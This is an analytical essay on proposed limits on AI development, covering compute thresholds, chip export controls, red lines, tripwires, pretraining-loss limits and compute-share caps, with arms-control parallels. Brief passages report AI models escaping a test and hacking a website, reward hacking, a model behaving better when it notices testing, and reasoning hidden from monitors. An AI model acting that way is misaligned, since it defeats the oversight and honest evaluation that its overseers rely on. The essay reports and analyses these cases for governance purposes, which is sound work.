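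The H20 is poor for training models but good for running finished ones, which depends heavily on memory speed. Chinese orders surged in early 2025, when companies were adopting DeepSeek's methods. Business Standard cites an estimate that the chip earned Nvidia $12–15 billion in a year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted tighter rules, argued that Chinese companies were also training models on the H20. In Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, the institute said that Tencent had installed H20s at a site where it trained a large model, probably violating a separate rule on supercomputers.

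A product made to fit one government's threshold can lose most of its value when that government changes its rules. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales that quarter before the requirement took effect, and a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments.

The government soon changed its mind again. In August President Trump offered to allow sales for 15 percent of the revenue, though Nvidia's finance chief said that no regulation required the payment, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2026 the bureau replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that scored below 21,000 and stayed under a limit on memory speed. The H200 qualified for this review, although it matches the H100's processing power and scores more than three times the 2023 threshold.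 Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) reported that by February the administration was willing to let ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, buy the H200, but Nvidia had not accepted the conditions. As with the Reaper drone, the United States left a threshold in place and became more willing to approve exports above it.

Without any rule, Nvidia would presumably have sold China the A100 and H100. The thresholds limited Nvidia to selling slower export models, much as Russia's export missile, the Iskander-E, has a shorter range than the army's version. They still allowed a large trade that a ban on all AI chips would have prevented. The thresholds may also have helped Chinese chipmakers. Fortune (2024) reported that customers were turning to domestic alternatives, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in early 2025 that the company's revenue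 from China had halved since the controls began. But China had wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, so the rules probably sped up this shift rather than starting it.

When companies complained that the 2022 rule had taken effect too quickly, the bureau answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire important manufacturing equipment and stockpile parts. The 1974 limit on nuclear tests had allowed a longer delay, giving testers 21 months to finish their large explosions before the 150-kiloton ceiling began.

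### Training thresholds that trigger duties

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, secure it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in this class, and the European Commission can add models trained with fewer operations.

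California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes this law and similar ones in New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Neither California nor the European Union forbids training a model above its threshold, so the thresholds are not ceilings. A developer that stays below one avoids some duties and public scrutiny.

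Coverage by a law also matters only as much as the duties the law imposes. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the incident. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company had opposed the law but then asked the state to strengthen it. Such a gap can exist even when a model exceeds the computing threshold, because the law must also define which incidents count.

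No developer is publicly known to have kept a model below either threshold to avoid these duties. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also quotes Kaplan as saying that many of the models used "considerably less".

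This is weak evidence of designing to the limit. Computing is expensive, so Anthropic had good reason to use less of it whatever the law said. In June, the company had also proposed federal legislation with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's (Anthropic, 2026). A company trying to escape regulation by staying under 10²⁶ would probably not have proposed a lower threshold.

A cluster of models just under 10²⁶ operations would be better evidence, but outsiders cannot estimate training compute accurately enough to find one. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models and now thinks that some of them used less than 10²⁶.

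### What a fixed ceiling would allow

Suppose governments turned California's threshold into a real ceiling and banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Developers could still improve their models by getting more out of each operation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast this has been happening. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability and related it to training by

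*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* the number of operations used to train it and *b* the quality of its algorithms. The constant *k* shows how much capability rises with more computing. From three families of Meta's Llama models, Ho and his co-authors put *k* at 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability the same, a developer could therefore divide the operations each year by *e* raised to the power 0.297/0.168, which is about six.

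The table applies this rate to the imagined ceiling, as well as the slower rate of threefold a year given in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

| Years after the ceiling begins | What 10²⁶ operations are worth at today's efficiency (sixfold) | The same at threefold | Operations needed to match today's 10²⁶ model (sixfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
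| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

After three years, a developer that obeyed the ceiling could train a model that today would take 216 times as many operations as the ceiling allows. Within about 15 months, a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵ and could fall below the European threshold as well as California's.

The ceiling would still slow progress. On Ho's scale, the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year from better algorithms and more computing together. With computing fixed, they would gain about 0.3 units a year, a little over half as much. Three years at that rate would add 0.9 units, somewhat less than the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

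These numbers are very uncertain. Across the three Llama families, the estimated yearly saving ranges from none to fiftyfold. Ho and his co-authors also assume that an improvement helps small and large training runs equally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements do little at small scale and help more as training runs grow. In his invented example, a method saves about 10 percent in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A ceiling would put some of those gains out of reach, so the sixfold estimate may be too high under one.

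Automated research could instead speed up algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that most work on algorithms is ordinary research and engineering, which AI may take over relatively early, and estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. If algorithms also became six times as efficient each year, the cost of reaching a given capability would fall nearly eightfold annually, and a $100 million training run would cost about $210,000 after three years. Inspectors would then have to watch far more computers than at the start.

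This is why backslashN called Anthropic's figures bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new algorithms public on the theory that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much computing the most worrying capabilities need. Anthropic's strongest public models, the Fable line, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that matching the first Fable model would still take about 10²⁶ operations with the improved methods of 2026. If methods improved sixfold a year, though, the requirement would not stay that high for long.

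A ceiling on training would also leave other kinds of computing unrestricted. Developers can let a finished model work longer on each question, or train a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho and his co-authors left small models trained this way out of their estimate because the operations used for the larger model can distort the result. A legal limit would have to specify whether those operations count.

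No limit exists yet, so none of this is diversion caused by one. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, when developers were free to use as much computing as they could buy. The American MIRV program was also well under way before anyone capped launchers. Developers already have strong reasons to work on efficiency, and a ceiling would give them another.

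### Thresholds as a first filter

Most of the people who proposed training thresholds did not mean them as ceilings. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use them to identify models that may be risky, then require notification and closer examination. What the developer must do would depend on the results. A threshold used this way can be crude without doing much harm, as long as regulators have another way to find dangerous models below it.

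A threshold of this kind has the advantage that a developer knows before training starts whether a model will exceed it, whereas tests of what a model can do require a trained model. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations used in pretraining at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 45 trillion tokens would need 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations.

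Advance knowledge also makes evasion easy. The developer of that model could cut its training text to 41 trillion tokens and finish just under 10²⁶. By Ho's formula, the model would lose about 0.016 units of capability, which the leading models gain in about ten days. Few cases are known, probably more because the duties are light than because they would be hard to avoid.

Governments can also revise a threshold. The Commerce Department restricted exports of the A800 and H800 about a year after its first rule, while the naval powers took eight years to limit the number of cruisers. The department could act quickly because it did not need China's agreement. Revising an international ceiling on training would require agreement among the countries involved.

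Whether to raise or lower the threshold is less obvious. As companies spend more on computing, a fixed threshold covers more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have crossed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, because an equally dangerous model will need fewer operations. Both arguments are sound, so no single threshold can keep the list of covered models short and still include every dangerous one.

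Anthropic's June proposal adds a second test to avoid this. It would cover only developers that pass 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, objected in November that a 10²⁵ threshold could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said it was about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations used by leading models. He may have meant Anthropic's proposal, but its second test would exempt most small companies. His figure for leading models is also at least ten times what most of the year's Claude models used.

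The second test would not cover a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic acknowledges in its proposal that the number of operations needed to train such a model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but he and OpenAI's chief scientist are now discussing limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text, not how many operations its training took.

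## Proposed limits on AI capabilities

A computing threshold limits an input to AI, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. Other proposals would limit what AI systems can do. Some would ban particular capabilities or behaviors outright. Others are tripwires, which would let a developer go past a dangerous capability only with certain safeguards in place. The newest, from OpenAI, would set a shared ceiling on a measured proxy for general ability.

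| Design | What it restricts | What it leaves open | Closest arms control case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | A named capability or behavior | Everything short of it | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Tripwire | Reaching a named capability without safeguards | Any capability, with safeguards | Case-by-case review of missile exports |
| Shared ceiling | A measured quantity | Growth up to the number, and in whatever the number misses | SALT launcher ceilings |

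### Red lines and the 2026 bill

In March 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other Western and Chinese scientists signed a statement in Beijing that set out five red lines for AI. They wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or act to increase its own power unduly. Nor should any system substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth red line was that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 public figures supported at its launch in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026.

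The Beijing statement recalls that scientists and governments worked together during the Cold War to avert nuclear catastrophe. The Global Call's organizers cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on biological weapons as examples of agreement between hostile powers. These treaties are better precedents for a red line than SALT because they prohibit something instead of capping it. But governments argued for decades about where the "manufacture" of a bomb begins under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a red line on self-improvement raises the same problem of deciding where the prohibited activity begins.

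In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), put forward five principles for legislation on 30 November, one of which is to slow self-improvement before it becomes fully automatic. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he describes self-improvement as a spectrum that runs from AI models writing code to filter training data, which they have done for years, to a model building its successor with no human involvement. The Beijing line falls close to the fully automatic end. A company could let AI do nearly all its research and still comply, as long as a person approved each step, much as Iran did 98 percent of the enrichment work for a bomb without crossing any level the treaty names.

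The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would address buildup below the limit by banning any system with certain "precursor" traits as well as superintelligent AI itself, as if the Non-Proliferation Treaty had banned enrichment plants along with bombs. This makes the bill broad, and Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November 2026 that it would criminalize today's AI. If so, its limit is below what developers already have and leaves them no room to build up. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. A narrower ban would be easier to pass, but Congress would again have to decide how much automated research counts as recursive self-improvement.

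### Tripwires

Most large developers have adopted tripwires of their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which a company names in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, notes that people with very different expectations about AI can support such promises because they take effect only when a model reaches the threshold. It also warns that the promises depend on accurate tests.

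A tripwire ties capability growth to safeguards instead of capping it, so a developer whose safeguards pass can keep going indefinitely. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares the approach to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected. Westover adds that nobody currently knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the judgment at the tripwire would be guesswork under commercial pressure.

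### OpenAI's loss limit

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. He proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Another limit would then follow. Unlike SALT II's overall ceiling, which was supposed to come down over time, these limits would move outward in steps, so the plan includes further growth.

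Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next one. To measure its loss, researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate", where the model sees the first three words and has to predict the fourth. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the loss, or log-perplexity, is

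*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*.

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the three terms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss is 0.80. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token is *e* raised to the power −*L*. Lower loss means better prediction, so a ceiling on capability would be a minimum loss.

Pachocki named no number for the first limit. But *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 and does not know what they will be. That range is therefore a natural place to imagine a limit. The table shows how close OpenAI is to it. The losses for the two oldest models come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), and those for the later models come from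 *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026).

| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Window where Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.70–0.68 | 50–51% |

These small differences in loss multiply over a long passage. A model with a loss of 0.70 would typically give a correct 100-token passage about 450 times the probability that GPT-6.2 Astra gives it. According to OpenAI, a model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

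How long the remaining room below a limit would last depends on which trend in pretraining loss continues. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since.

| Starting point | Room left before 0.70–0.68 | Time at the 2026 rate | Time at the earlier rate |
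|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.061–0.081 | 5–6 months | 2.8–3.7 years |
| Unreleased model | 0.032–0.052 | 2–4 months | 1.5–2.4 years |

At the recent rate, OpenAI's best internal model would reach the window in early 2027. Negotiating SALT I took two and a half years. The faster trend is based on less than a year of data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sharp bend in the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts Ord's explanation, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of test text is small.

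An equal loss limit would let weaker companies catch up with OpenAI, as the equal ceiling agreed at Vladivostok let the Soviet Union catch up in MIRVs. That might be acceptable, since a world with five companies at a loss of 0.70 may still be safer than one where any of them is far beyond it. But the total amount of very capable AI would grow greatly even if every company complied.

### Growth outside pretraining

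After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as intended. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of this stage. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it. Anthropic scores models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. 机器之心 reproduces the scores for several OpenAI models.

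| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the industry had agreed in 2023 to keep every model's loss at or above 0.90, OpenAI could still have built o3, the strongest of the four models, but not the weaker GPT-4.5. The limit would have let scores rise by 22 points, just as the SALT launcher freeze let warheads double. Similarly, three successive Claude Sonnet models in 2024 and 2025 had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

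Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He took 19 publicly downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a line that predicts each model's capability score from its loss and release date. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so 52 percent of the progress (range 35 to 75) did not depend on lower loss. The result hardly changed when he measured loss on ordinary web text instead of code, which answers one complaint about OpenAI's figures.

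If the same holds for the leading companies, a loss limit could at most halve the rate of progress, which happens to be about as much slowing as the fixed computing ceiling in the last section would produce. Ivanov is unsure that his result carries over, particularly if developers could improve only the later stages. The 52 percent figure is for companies that were free to spend on pretraining. If a limit made further pretraining pointless, they would move people and computers into reinforcement learning and might speed up progress there.

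Kaplan thinks this diversion would make AI more dangerous as well as less restrained. According to 机器之心's account of his argument, a company would take a small, cheap base model and train it very hard with rewards. Anthropic runs thousands of such training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to maximize its reward instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's figures for four recent models offer some support. On its scale of misaligned behavior, where lower is better, the scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, through 3.10 and 2.79, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

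Four models from one company are thin evidence, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice it was being tested, so it may just have behaved better under observation. OpenAI has the opposite worry, because it has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models would improve too. The two companies therefore disagree about which kind of growth is more dangerous, whereas in 1969 Gerard Smith could assume that a warhead was the same thing whichever missile carried it.

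If reinforcement learning grew under such a limit, it would also be hard to show that the limit was the cause. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all its progress in that period came from later training, even though no agreement was in force. Evidence of diversion would have to show that companies shifted effort away from pretraining after an agreement was signed, and they would need to publish their computing budgets from before the signing.

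### A limit that is cheap to get around

Designers of treaty cruisers and the *Deutschland* class had to make real sacrifices to stay within 10,000 tons, and Nvidia gave up 85 percent of the H100's processing power to sell the H20. By contrast, a developer might be able to meet a limit on pretraining loss while giving up almost nothing, because customers buy finished models and don't pay for a low pretraining loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several changes that would raise the measured loss without weakening the final product. A company could alter how it winds down the last phase of pretraining, add goals besides predicting the next token, or leave the test text in a format the model has rarely seen. It could also move some next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage.

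In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give an extreme example of a capable model with a high loss. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns a probability of zero to every token containing it. Since −ln 0 is infinite, its loss is infinite, even though it could excel at everything else. An auditor would spot this at once, but detecting subtler versions would require someone competent to read the training code and data, or to retrain the model briefly and see whether hidden ability came back. They add that honest cases could be just as difficult. A company may have a good technical reason to start training its models to predict several tokens together, but its loss would then no longer mean the same thing.

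Larsen and colleagues still consider a numerical limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. Davidmanheim agrees that loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, except by someone determined to sabotage the measurement. Kaplan prefers capability scores because a company that wants a lower score has to sell a worse product or lie.

Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, are easier to correct for. Suppose one company's tokenizer splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens and another's splits it into 320. If both companies' models give the whole passage the same probability, and the first has a loss of 0.76 per token, the second has a loss of 0.59. If the limit barred losses below 0.70, only the second company would be in breach, although their models predict equally well. Davidmanheim raised this because Anthropic's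 tokenizer produces more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff members replied that they had not made a detailed proposal and that the adjustment was simple.

They are right about the adjustment. Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives 0.19 for both models in the example. Ivanov made this kind of correction for 19 models from different companies. American seismologists needed years to agree on a similar correction for Soviet rock. The companies also have to agree on a common text, since each now tests its models on its own data. Until they do, people can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Outsiders can't tell how far Anthropic's best internal model, at 0.225 on Anthropic's own scale, is from OpenAI's window. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could put together a shared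 test fairly easily.

### Research waiting behind the line

A limit on finished models does not stop anyone from learning how to build better ones. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, which Kaplan also warned about. AI Futures calls the result an overhang. Rivals could steal the unused methods, and capabilities could jump when the limit moved or a company broke it. Iran did something similar when it kept developing centrifuges under the 2015 deal and later installed them.

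If OpenAI stopped at 0.70 for a year while its researchers kept finding improvements at the 2026 rate, its next model could go straight to about 0.54. The industry would have gained a year in which nobody had the more capable model, followed by a much larger step than any so far. The size of that step is an upper estimate, because researchers learn a good deal by training the large models a limit would forbid.

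Larsen and colleagues answer that almost every way of slowing AI delays some progress that can then happen quickly once the limit is lifted. They argue that the delay is worthwhile unless the later acceleration does more harm than the extra time does good, and that governments might lift the limit gradually or never. They support OpenAI's idea on balance, as one part of a larger scheme, and would like it much more if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. They also find it plausible that further training could already turn today's pretrained models into an automated researcher, which could then design smarter systems despite the limit.

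A small version of the experiment is already under way. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are a few months apart. But Anthropic's research continues, and Lifland estimates with the AI Futures Project's model that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate does not contradict Ivanov's, because delaying one training run is a much weaker measure than a lasting limit. It does show how quickly research accumulated during a pause could make up the lost time.

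### Limiting the share of computing instead

The AI Futures Project itself proposes restricting research directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that a company log all its computing, sort it by purpose and publish each purpose's share, perhaps every two weeks, with an outside auditor checking the figures. The company would then cap the share used to make models more capable.

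| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the accompanying blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't expect this delay to be enough, and would use it to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

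This design covers reinforcement learning, algorithms and data as well as pretraining, so it restricts the main substitutes that a loss limit leaves open. But a company could still rent computers that its auditor never sees, or call capability research safety research. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot sharply define the difference, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that unmonitored computers would undermine nearly every restriction on AI research, so governments need audited disclosures whichever restriction they choose. Anthropic has begun publishing how it allocates its own computing, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

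A cap on capability research's share of computing still allows that research to grow, because the company's total computing can grow. Cutting the share from 66 to 15 percent would leave capability research with less than a quarter of its present computing. If the total doubled every year, research would regain its present amount in a little over two years, though it would still have far less than it would without the cap. By then, better algorithms would also let researchers do more with the same computing.

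Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether safety work needs to take computing from capability research. In his economic model of a period of very rapid progress, a company can take it from customers instead. Where full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, shifting customers' computing to safety early on cuts the chance to 51 percent. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research lowered it by less than one additional percentage point. These results depend on his assumptions about how much a given amount of computing improves safety, which nobody has measured. The remaining 51 percent risk also makes them a weak argument against slowing capability research as well.

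Amodei favors a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. Lifland's model suggests that the longer period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and the shorter one by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate computing caps as about equal to such delays or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed. Kaplan's plan, as 机器之心 describes it, keeps loss as an early warning but adds capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and the share of research that AI does itself.

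States have often preferred limits that hurt their rivals more. The two companies do not seem to fit this pattern well, because a limit on their published scores would probably stop Anthropic first. Anthropic's best internal model scores 186.3 on its capability index and its best released model scores 179.4, compared with 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison favors Claude, however, because Anthropic tested it in its best internal setup.

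### Would a limit license what it permits?

Ford told reporters in 1974 that the United States had an obligation to stay up to its missile ceiling. No AI company has made a similar argument, since no limit exists, but a company with a model at 0.71 could say that the whole industry had examined the question and agreed that 0.71 was acceptable. Once the monitoring milestone had been met, it might add that it was now entitled to go on to the next limit.

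Few writers warn directly that AI red lines would legitimize everything short of them. Westover comes closest when he predicts that safety reviews would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". But he is writing about tripwires, and he objects that reviewers would pass dangerous models, not that a sound limit would make lesser dangers seem acceptable. Larsen and colleagues consider a related risk, that a loss standard might displace limits on other kinds of training, as the 150-kiloton treaty was used for years to argue against a full test ban. They think a first standard is more likely to make further ones easier.

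Amodei seems to have anticipated that a limit could legitimize whatever falls below it. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" on safety regulation, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. The last provision would have real force, because a court could find a company negligent for a model that broke no limit. Merely stating that a limit is not a target would do less, since the White House said this about the Vladivostok ceiling and Ford treated it as a target anyway.

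### Where the arms control comparison fails

Counting systems, the basis of SALT, would accomplish little for AI because a trained model can be copied. Each additional missile has to be built, but a company that has trained one model can run as many copies as its computers can handle, and a thief who steals the file has the model too. A single breach could therefore matter as much as a thousand. Inspectors can also confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching it happen, whereas nobody can prove that a deleted model has no surviving copy.

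AI developers learn much of what a model can do only after training it, sometimes long after, whereas naval architects knew a cruiser's tonnage and guns before construction began. As Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, said of OpenAI's chart, nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This unpredictability is a problem for red lines and tripwires, which name capabilities in advance. It is also the best argument for limiting loss, which developers can forecast and then measure before reinforcement learning starts. But it makes it impossible to know whether a loss limit of 0.70 is far too strict or already too late.

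One AI system can also serve many purposes. A model that helps design vaccines may have most of the capabilities needed to help develop a pathogen. Enrichment plants are a closer parallel than missiles, so the long dispute over Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably a better guide to AI red lines than the SALT talks. Even that parallel is imperfect, because inspectors could distinguish uranium enriched to 4 percent from uranium enriched to 90 percent, and AI capabilities may be harder to measure.

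The parties also differ. An arms control treaty binds governments, which no higher authority can punish. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, so agreeing between themselves to hold back their products could break antitrust law. Such an agreement would not bind Chinese developers, which Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. But a government can fine a company, order it to open its records, or shut down a training run. Nixon and Brezhnev had no such power over each other and could only count what their satellites could see.
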